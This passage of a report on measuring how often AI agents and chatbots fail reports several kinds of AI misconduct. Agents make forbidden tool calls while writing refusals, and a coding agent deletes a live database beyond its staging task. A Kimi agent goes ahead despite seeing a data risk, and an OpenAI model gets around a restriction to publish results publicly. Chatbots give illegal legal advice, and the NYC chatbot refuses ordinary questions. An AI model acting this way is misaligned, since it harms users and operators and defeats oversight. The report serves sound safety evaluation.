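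AgentHarm, another test from 2024, gave models harmful tasks with simulated tools and found the models surprisingly compliant. It scored refusals and completed harm separately, and sometimes a model refused only after using several tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) set out to count such cases. It gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, and requests for data that the models were not supposed to access. Most requests used some form of trickery. The table shows how often three of the models made no forbidden tool call under three versions of the system prompt.

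| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt stressing safety | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2's final reply was a refusal in 266 runs, but in 211 of those it had also made a forbidden tool call. A reviewer who read only the final replies would have counted all 266 runs as safe. These are attack tests, so they don't measure how often the model fails in everyday use, but they show that a written refusal is poor evidence of what the model did with its tools.

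Two or three sentences in the system prompt changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 percentage points, a much larger effect than in the earlier chat experiments. An operator might tell an agent to use its tools freely without intending any harm.

Cartagena and Teixeira are cautious about Claude's lead because Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. They interpret this mainly as a tendency to avoid tools. But making no tool calls is often the right response to a forbidden request, and Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 runs with legitimate requests.

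### Changing only the software around the model

Going from chat to browsing changes both the task and the software, but several studies from 2026 keep the task the same and change only the harness. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent the same 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first with no harness and then in five harnesses built for scientists. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any reply was harmful. The table shows the change in the failure rate for plainly worded requests, in percentage points. Each request accounts for two points.

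| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave a harmful reply to 2% of the requests on its own and to 72% in DrugAgent. With the same model and requests, the ratio k of hidden to visible failure rates would be 36 for an operator that chose DrugAgent and 1 for one that chose STELLA.

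Judging by GPT-6-Luna's column, newer models may be losing this weakness. But when Lee and colleagues used an automated attack that adapts to the model's refusals, it succeeded on 8–30% of requests to GPT-6-Luna inside the harnesses, compared with 2% for the bare model. They do not yet know which part of a harness causes the difference.

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that covered 11 models and five harnesses on 212 programming tasks, each containing a trap. Software checked whether harm had occurred, such as a secret leaving the system. Each task had a harmless twin, and a task counted only if the agent could complete the twin, so that agents were not rated safe merely because they were incapable of the work. Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 20.9% of tasks in Claude Code and 28.7% in a bare-bones harness called Mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 caused harm least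 often in Mini-SWE-agent (28.4%) and most often in OpenAI's Codex (77.0%).

These rates are high partly because one harmful run out of four was enough to count, and partly because Feng and colleagues had switched off the harnesses' approval steps and built-in isolation. They also found that Codex's instructions tell the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, which may help explain the differences. In one run, Kimi K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but went ahead because its instructions told it to work without approval. It stopped in another run with the same instructions.

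*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects on average. It compared 60,112 scored answers from six models to questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal, asked directly and through three common harness designs. With two of the designs, safety scores stayed within 2 percentage points of those from direct use. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points. Part of that drop comes from how safety was measured, because the third design often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and changing the question format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points.

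His averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On the flattery questions, the third design lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. His questions also gave the models little chance to do damage with a tool, which may be why the average effects look mild compared with those in the chemistry and programming studies.

Ordinary failures depend on the harness too. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed how a harness shortened old tool results and responded when the work stalled. When context was tightly limited, the same model solved 72 of 169 programming tasks with the changed harness and 43 with the original. When context was ample, the two versions did about equally well on two of three tests. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that a harness that helps one model can hurt another, so an operator cannot simply look up the best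 one.

According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), safety depends on the environment as well as the model and the harness. The environment includes passwords left in files and the systems those passwords open. It is harder to put in a benchmark than the model or the harness, so the experiments mostly vary those two.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Another company, Railway, hosted the database but had no part in running the model.

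The AI Incident Database records that the agent was working on a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to founder Jer Crane's account, retold by The Daily WTF, the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume and creating a new one. It searched the files it could reach, found an access token for Railway and sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database.

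The database's backups also appeared to be lost. Crane wrote in a post saved on Readwise that the newest copy he could recover was three months old, and that Railway had deleted the data without asking for confirmation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered all the data.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the token and the request, although the two companies had reason to blame each other. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that its set-up process steered people towards the broad kind. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while a deletion requested through its API took effect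 at once.

Each company could see a different part of this. The entries for Anthropic and Cursor are inferences from how such products work, and the one for Anthropic is correct only if the requests reached its servers and the company kept the text.

| Company | What it could have seen | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the developer | The agent's plan, the command and the reply from Railway | Whether the volume was live, and whether the data came back |
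| Cursor, the tool's maker | The whole session, from the instruction to the deletion | What the token allowed at Railway |
| PocketOS, the customer | Its own files, the task it had set and the outage | How much the token allowed, and the command before it ran |
| Railway, the database host | The account, the token's reach and the volume about to go | That an agent had sent the request, and that its task concerned only staging |

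Before the deletion, Cursor could have known that the task concerned only staging, and Railway could have known that the request would delete a live volume, but neither had both facts. Even if Anthropic had watched every request as it arrived, it would have had to guess whether the volume mattered.

Tom's Hardware reported that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. An agent can still make the same mistake just as often, but the customer can now undo it. A token limited to staging would also have protected the live database. Both measures make a failure less severe without lowering the model's failure rate, and the developer controls neither.

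Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this one case without a total, such as the number of sessions in which an agent could reach a powerful credential. Cursor could perhaps count those sessions for its own product, but Anthropic would find it much harder because it has no reliable way to link separate API calls. Fortune (2025) reported a similar, earlier case from July 2025, in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an order to freeze all changes. The two cases show that such failures happen, but they are little evidence of how often.

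### Developers' own tests of agents

Developers could fairly object that they no longer test their models only in chat. The fictional dilemmas in Anthropic's training experiments resemble simulated workplaces. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on prompt injection in browsers, which cut the success rate of attacks from double digits to about 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. That is a large improvement, but *Building Browser Agents* considers a 1% rate unacceptable for an agent with full access.

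OpenAI has published an account of what such testing can miss. In 2026 its staff began using, under monitoring, a model built to work alone for very long periods, and it did things that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. In one case, it was told to post its results only on an internal chat service, but it got around a restriction and published them on a public site. In another, it took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but together amounted to something nobody would have approved.

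OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents, and added a monitor that tracks an entire session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

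This is good evidence that realistic testing works, since doing better on the tests built from incidents also led to safer behaviour in use. But OpenAI was the developer, the operator and the users' employer, so it could follow a session from start to finish and ask its staff what they had wanted. It cannot do either for an agent that a pharmacy runs. OpenAI also writes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use.

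Developers publish documents known as model cards or system cards with new models. Gringras writes that the benchmarks in these documents for bias, truthfulness and similar traits still use direct requests to the bare model. A card may therefore combine agent tests for some dangers with chat tests for others, and an operator should check which kind of test produced each number.

Even a good agent test has to hold constant many things that operators decide for themselves: the harness, the wording of the system prompt, the tools, which steps need a person's approval, what the agent's credentials give it access to, and whether anyone can reverse a deletion. Five harnesses, three styles of prompt, three approval settings and four levels of access make 180 combinations per model. Running the 212 tasks of Feng and colleagues four times in each combination would take about 153,000 runs, nearly twice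 as many as in their whole study.

A large developer could afford to test many combinations of harness, tools and task, but it would not know how to weight the results, because only operators and the makers of harnesses know how common each combination is. It would also miss some combinations altogether. For example, it would probably not think to test a task in a staging environment where a nearby file contains a forgotten token for the live system.

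The pharmacy has only one combination to test, and it can rehearse the nightly job on a copy of its own systems, with fake customers and credentials that give no access to anything real. By the rule of three, 150 nights without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate per task is below about 2%. Those nights would include 30,000 steps, as many as the pharmacy would need to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per step. Counting whole nights is safer because the result holds whether or not mistakes within a night depend on one another. The rehearsals have to resemble real nights, including the messy supplier websites, and the pharmacy would have to repeat them after changing the model, the harness or the agent's permissions.

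## What developers' reports on misuse can and cannot show

Rehearsals can reveal an honest operator's failures but not deliberate misuse. Most public evidence about misuse comes from developers' reports on accounts they have caught and closed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation (training one model on another's answers), Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The report describes about 44 cases, depending on how one splits linked groups.

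| Area | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 6 | One activist who got into at least 14 organisations |
| Influence operations | 9 | An advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites |
| Surveillance | 10 | A phone-monitoring system in Mali |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | A guided rocket in Yemen, which apparently failed its test |
| Biology | 5 | A grant application for research on a dangerous virus |
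| Scams | 1 | A network of more than 20 dating apps |
| Covert distillation | 7 | A campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba |

Anthropic writes that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse", so this table does not show that influence operations are nine times as common as scams. Each case also counts as one, though the cases differ enormously in size. In one biology case, a customer of a reseller spent about an hour on a grant application, while the Alibaba campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges.

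### How Anthropic found them

Anthropic found most of the cases through its own detection systems and investigations. It then banned the accounts, adjusted its safeguards, and passed information to authorities and other companies where it thought that was appropriate.

Two of the nine influence cases began with outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic, where a Russian speaker was using Claude to produce material for a radio station. According to the project, Wagner had created and funded the station. The project also independently confirmed who was involved. The second tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its service. This tip led Anthropic to an account used to write batches of fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

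Anyone in range could hear the radio station, but only Anthropic could read the instructions behind the scripts. Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer observe an influence operation once the material is public, and it relies on other researchers to find out what happened next. In a case aimed at Malaysia, the operators' own dashboard recorded millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify. In another case, Anthropic could not confirm whether testimony written with Claude for the United Nations had reached its audience.

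### The surveillance system in Mali

The Mali case shows that closing an account can achieve little. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a system called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but at the subscriber's request, the part of the system that writes dossiers no longer checks for one.

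Claude helped design and program the system, but the agency does not need Claude to run it because the finished product uses a language model installed on local machines. Anthropic's ban on the consultant interrupted further development but left the existing system in place.

Anthropic also cannot measure the harm in this case from the model's traffic. It could count the consultant's programming requests, but the number of people under surveillance depends on what the agency does afterwards. If the agency wrote 10,000 dossiers next year, Anthropic's count would not change. Anthropic cites reports that Malian security services have detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures, but it does not connect any particular detention to Lakana 360. Evidence of such a connection would have to come from the agency's files, the phone companies or the people affected.

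### Misuse through an API or another company's product

The Malian consultant was a direct subscriber. Several other cases came through an API or an intermediary, where it is harder to tell who the end user is and what the product does.

The dating apps are the clearest example of an operator deceiving its own end users. A studio in China advertised that all the apps' users were human, but Claude was playing about three quarters of the people in the feed. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. A reviewer would have needed to see the apps' advertising to recognize the deception.

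In a biology case, a platform used a service with zero data retention to give dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform first drew attention when Anthropic's safety classifier blocked a grant application. Anthropic closed the associated accounts in May, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

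Some attackers hid by using keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. One key remained in use for about three weeks, and the activist in the table used only stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign.

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, according to Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore see text from people who thought they were using Kimi.

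The report does not describe any case as coming through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Claude. Anthropic does not receive the text from these services, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare there.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published some cases in collections and others in reports on one or two operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, covers two groups of accounts, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers one. Counting cases per report would therefore mostly measure how OpenAI chooses to publish them.

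OpenAI's latest misuse report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on October 8 and covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it using the models to create campaign material. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) adds that much of what the group's fake research centre published seemed to be original work by employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

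A model can play a small part in a large operation. OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads, and had never disrupted one at that level. Anthropic's highest rating in September was Category 4, for the radio operation. Readers can use the shared scale to compare the reach of operations, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

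Google has a wider range of evidence. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines what Google saw on its own model, Gemini, with its own research and evidence from Mandiant, its business that helps organisations after a break-in. An investigator called in by a victim can find signs of AI use whichever company's model the attacker chose, even if the model ran on the attacker's own machine. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers both Gemini and tools from outside Google. In May, Google also reported an attack tool that exploited a previously unknown software flaw and that it believed was developed with AI, the first such tool it had found. Finding it may have prevented a large attack. Evidence from investigators also has gaps, because victims who never notice a break-in do not call an investigator.

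### What a documented case establishes

A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something does not happen. The Mali report shows that a national surveillance system does not need a large engineering team. The dating apps show that a developer can serve a fraudulent product even when every exchange looks ordinary. A random sample of a few thousand requests would probably have missed both cases.

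The reports also help people decide what to look for. Anthropic concluded from the biology cases that a classifier cannot reliably infer a scientist's intentions from text alone, and that the company should give its most capable biology tools only to users it has vetted. Operators can learn from the key thefts to protect their own keys as carefully as any other password to their live systems.

Outsiders cannot read the logs, so they cannot easily judge how far to trust the details. Some cases have independent support. A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product much like one that Anthropic found in 2026, and Microsoft had already written about part of a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of the accusations, since the seven distillation cases concern rival developers.

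### Why the reports give no rate

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026, Anthropic wrote that this use of AI had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals. It may well have spread, but a company that has seen one such campaign can recognize the next more easily, so it would find more of them even if their number stayed the same.

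Let N be the number of requests in a year, p the share of them that are misuse, and s the share of that misuse the developer detects. If it makes no false accusations, the expected number of detections is

N × p × s

Suppose a developer detects 50 misuse requests in one year and 100 in the next. With invented figures, any of the last four rows could explain the rise:

| | Requests (N) | Misuse per million (p) | Share detected (s) | Actual misuse | Detected |
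|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 500 million | 2 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| More traffic | 1,000 million | 2 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| More misuse per request | 500 million | 4 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Better detection | 500 million | 2 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Less misuse, much better detection | 500 million | 1 | 20% | 500 | 100 |

In the bottom row, misuse has halved while the number of detections has doubled. Detections could also fall without a fall in misuse if customers moved to cloud hosts, where the developer does not receive their traffic. If a developer receives 60% of traffic and detects 10% of the misuse in it, it detects 6% of all misuse, assuming misuse is equally common in the traffic it does not receive. If that hidden share grew from 40% to 70%, detections would halve without any change in users' behaviour.

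Anthropic describes conventional weapons as a new category since its November 2025 report, and says it found most of the six weapons cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. More people may have begun using Claude for weapons, Anthropic may have begun looking harder, or both.

The September report does not give N or s. If Anthropic published N, readers could divide confirmed detections by requests to get a lower limit on p, since s cannot exceed 100%. The report's biology chapter comes closest to a survey. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The chapter gives the period and the target group but not the number of accounts searched, and the search began with institutions already under suspicion.

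Companies also choose which cases of misuse to publish. A company that picks novel cases will stop writing about a kind of misuse once it becomes routine, so the number of published cases could fall just as that misuse becomes common.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a much larger count of 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026. These bans cover all sorts of violations, including use from unsupported countries, and one group can hold thousands of accounts. Moonshot's network had 5,380. Anthropic also received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but only about 0.4% of the bans in the same period. The share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4% if many wrongly banned people did not appeal.

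According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. This figure looks more like a rate. It doesn't depend on the total amount of use, but it does depend on the share of each kind of use that OpenAI recognises. Someone asking whether a message is a scam has no reason to hide their purpose, while a scammer does. If OpenAI recognised 90% of requests to identify scams and 30% of requests to help run them, the first would appear three times as common even if the two were equally common.

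Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that AI companies should report on a regular schedule and use the same methods and categories each year. That would remove some of the confusion, but s would still be unknown, and it would still change whenever a company improved its detectors.

A random audit is a poor way to measure s, although it worked well for the pharmacy's missing warnings. If 2 requests in a million are misuse, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.6% chance of including even one. Even if the sample did include one, the auditor might not recognise it. In a Russian procurement case, Anthropic found that each request looked mundane. Sampling whole accounts and reading their histories would work better, where the developer has kept the histories and is allowed to read them. A developer could also have testers imitate known kinds of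 misuse and count how many attempts it caught, but that would measure s only for people who behave like the testers.

### Estimating the total from two companies' lists

Another possible remedy is for two developers to compare their lists of detected operations and use the overlap to estimate the total, including operations neither detected. Ecologists could estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

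Suppose company A has found 40 operations and company B has found 50, with 10 on both lists. A found 10 of B's 50, or 20%. If A also found 20% of all operations, its 40 are a fifth of the total, which must be 200:

40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200

The two lists contain 80 different operations, so both companies would have missed another 120. Ten matches is a small number, so even if the method's assumptions held, a standard 95% range for the total would run from about 110 to 270. But the assumptions fail here, in ways that push the estimate both up and down.

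**The two companies can observe different sets of operations.** An operation that uses only Claude cannot appear on OpenAI's list. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes finding more groups that seemed to use several models, and its 2026 report of the same title adds that such activity is "not always limited to one AI model". Many groups may still use only one. Suppose 150 operations use only A's model, 200 use only B's and 50 use both, and each company detects a fifth of those on its own service. The lists would again have 40 and 50 entries, but only about 2 operations would appear on both. The formula would then give an estimate of 1,000 operations, when there are 400.

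**The companies tell each other what they find.** OpenAI's tip about Kenya, for example, broke the method's requirement that being on one list makes an operation no more likely to be on the other. If 6 of the 10 shared operations were on A's list only because B had reported them, A would have found 34 by itself, 4 of them also on B's list, and the estimate would rise from 200 to 425.

**Both companies catch only careless operations.** Suppose there are 1,000 operations, of which 50 are careless and 950 are too well hidden for either company to find. If each company independently catches 80% of the careless ones, each lists 40, and about 32 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 50, which is the correct number of careless operations but leaves out the other 950.

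**Matching entries are hard to identify.** Companies give the same group different names, and Anthropic doesn't name the institutions or countries in its biology cases. If 5 of the 10 matches went unrecognised, the estimate would double to 400. One list might also count a returning group once while another counts it twice. For example, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) covers a Russian operation that the company had already written about a year earlier and that also used other companies' AI tools.

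A trusted outside body could reduce some of these errors if developers gave it every confirmed case, not just the published ones. It could match the cases, leave out those that came from tips and limit the comparison to groups known to use both services. It still could not count the groups that neither company can detect, including any that run downloaded models on their own machines.

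## Two chatbots whose errors were found from outside, at Air Canada and New York City

Air Canada and New York City had no reason to hide what they were using their chatbots for, unlike people who misuse a model. The airline's chatbot was meant to answer questions about fares, and the city's was meant to help shopkeepers follow its rules. Both were on public websites, where anyone could check their answers. Even so, it took a passenger to expose the airline's error and reporters to expose the city's.

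### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided a dispute over $880. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could get the discount by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply also linked to a page on the same website stating that the discount did not apply after travel.

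Moffatt flew both ways at full fare and applied for the refund well within the 90 days, but the airline did not allow applications after travel. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

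Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

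The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. It relied on its contract terms as well, but never gave him a copy of them. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to a slip in arithmetic.)

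The decision does not identify the software or a supplier, and Rivers remarks that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have run on a language model or picked from replies an employee had written in advance. The case is therefore good evidence about who is responsible for what a chatbot says, but we can learn little from it about how language models fail.

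### What Air Canada could have counted

Air Canada learned of the error a year before the decision made it public. If the chatbot used prewritten replies, an employee could have read the one on bereavement fares and seen that everyone who received it got the wrong rule. The airline would then only have had to count those people. If a language model wrote a new reply each time, the airline would have had to find its records of conversations about bereavement, if it kept them, and compare each with its policy. A supplier that stored the conversations could have done the same with a copy of the policy.

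The refund department could also have counted late applications from people who mentioned the chatbot. That count would have been too low because it would have missed customers who got the wrong answer and then read the linked page, and those who gave up after a first refusal. Moffatt had a screenshot and kept writing for months, which most people would not do for a few hundred dollars.

Moffatt's complaint proves only that the chatbot's error rate was above zero. If 2,000 people had asked it about late refunds, it could have misled only Moffatt, or 0.05% of them, or it could have misled all 2,000 if the rest never applied or never complained.

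The decision contains no such count. The tribunal needed only one wrong answer and one loss to settle the claim, and a dispute this small would not have justified a study of chat records. Air Canada also had a reason not to publish a count. If 1,000 other customers had lost as much as Moffatt, it would have alerted them to claims worth about $650,000 in total.

### New York's chatbot for business owners

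In October 2023, New York City announced a pilot chatbot for people who run or want to start a business. The mayor's office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use In NYC Government* promised them "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, told the city council that the city had contracted with Microsoft to build it and that the financial terms were unclear.

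Five months after the launch, reporters asked it about laws they could look up. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, first published in March 2024, describes answers that would have gotten a business into trouble:

| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, apart from some small buildings where the owner or the owner's family lives |
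| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No |

A housing lawyer then tried the chatbot herself, and it told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant. The Markup found similar errors in other languages.

The city's technology office replied that the chatbot was a pilot and had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers", but did not say how many answers were wrong. Microsoft at first declined to comment. Days later, the company said it was working with city employees to make the answers accurate, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. At the time, the chatbot was telling Offenhartz that a restaurant could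 serve cheese that a rat had bitten.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the service running and argued that technology improves by letting users find the problems. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024) reports that the city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Earlier that March, the city's commissioner for small businesses had brought up the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government."

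### From a reporter's test to a rate

The Markup had ten of its staff separately ask the chatbot the voucher question, and all ten got the wrong answer. If the answers were independent, this outside test shows with 95% confidence that the chatbot was wrong on that question at least 74% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. However, one Markup reporter had earlier gotten the right answer, and so did Quartz.

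But this rate applies to only one question. If 1 user in 500 asked about vouchers, getting all of those answers wrong would add only 0.2 percentage points to the chatbot's overall failure rate. The Markup does not say how many questions it asked, so ten errors could come from 20 questions or from 1,000. Its reporters also chose topics on which a wrong answer would matter. A chatbot that was wrong 1% of the time would have about a 95% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 300 questions, and one would be enough for a story.

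The error rate on questions of this kind was probably high, because the lawyer and the Associated Press found new errors as soon as they looked. No one can calculate the rate from the published examples.

Because the chatbot was public, an outsider could have estimated its failure rate more closely by picking 200 of the city's 2,000 business pages at random, writing a question from each and checking the answers. This would have given a failure rate per page, which still differs from the rate per user because people ask about some pages far more than others.

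Only the city could match the questions people actually asked with the answers they got. It had the text, a feedback form and lawyers who knew the rules. Checking 300 randomly chosen answers at ten minutes each would have taken the lawyers 50 hours. If they had found 30 wrong, the city could have estimated the failure rate at between about 7% and 14%. It would have had to draw the sample promptly, because it promised to delete the data within 30 days, except when reviewing questions to improve the service.

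Microsoft would have needed the city's permission and legal knowledge to do this. The Markup did not name the model in its reports. If it was an OpenAI model, Microsoft would not have sent OpenAI the questions.

It is less clear why the city published no figure. Officials were presenting the chatbot as a success, and they could respond to any particular error by saying it was a pilot. Complaints were also going outside the city government. A restaurant trade group told The Markup that a business owner had already alerted the group to inaccuracies.

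### The city's accuracy figures

The city eventually calculated the chatbot's accuracy, and an audit made the results public. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) covers the whole online portal that included the chatbot. The comptroller, who is the city's chief auditor, and the technology office looked at much the same records from the summer of 2025 and disagreed about what they meant.

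| Figure | Who used it | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 95% accurate | Technology office | Used the count of "user prompts recorded" |
| 84.8% to 92.7% accurate | Comptroller | Used the number of questions asked |
| About 2.25% negative feedback | Technology office | Negative votes as a share of all responses |
| 71% negative feedback | Comptroller | 50 negative votes out of 70 |

The audit does not explain how a recorded prompt differs from a question asked, but the error rate is under 5% or as much as 15% depending on which is counted. The technology office also left out answers it had classed as having "Room for Improvement", and its August report listed no inconsistent answers, although the auditors got them easily. The chatbot refused to answer a question about rubbish disposal, then answered the identical question in detail. It could help with a summer programme for a "5 year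 old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", which makes it harder to use for people still learning English.

The two feedback figures seem to use about the same number of negative votes but different denominators. Users asked just over 2,200 questions in July and August, and 50 negative votes are 2.3% of that total. The technology office in effect counted everyone who did not vote as satisfied, while the comptroller's percentage covers only the few who voted. If we assume nothing about the users who did not vote, and count at most one vote per answer, the share of answers that disappointed someone could be anywhere from 2.3% to 99.1%. Even an exact figure would measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, since a restaurant owner who wants to stop taking cash may be pleased to be told, wrongly, that it is legal.

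The chatbot received only about 35 questions a day, so one employee could have read every answer, and the city did not need to rely on votes or samples. The comptroller's staff did not estimate an error rate from their own tests either, and they state that the results cannot be projected to all answers. They recommended structured testing of the chatbot. The technology office rejected this recommendation, saying it already did such testing, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. It also rejected the staff's six other recommendations.

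In 2024 the chatbot's typical failure was confident, wrong legal advice. The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In 2025 the auditors mostly describe refusals and inconsistency, including a failure to answer who the mayor was. A refusal is safer than advice to break the law, so comparing the two years by accuracy alone would hide both the improvement in safety and the loss of usefulness.

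Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams, announced in January 2026 that he would close the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable". According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* (2026), a member of his transition team had read the site's reporting and suggested the closure to save money. News coverage and a budget gap led the city to take the chatbot down by February 4, when the public still had no agreed figure for how often it was wrong.

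### A German court on who answers for a chatbot

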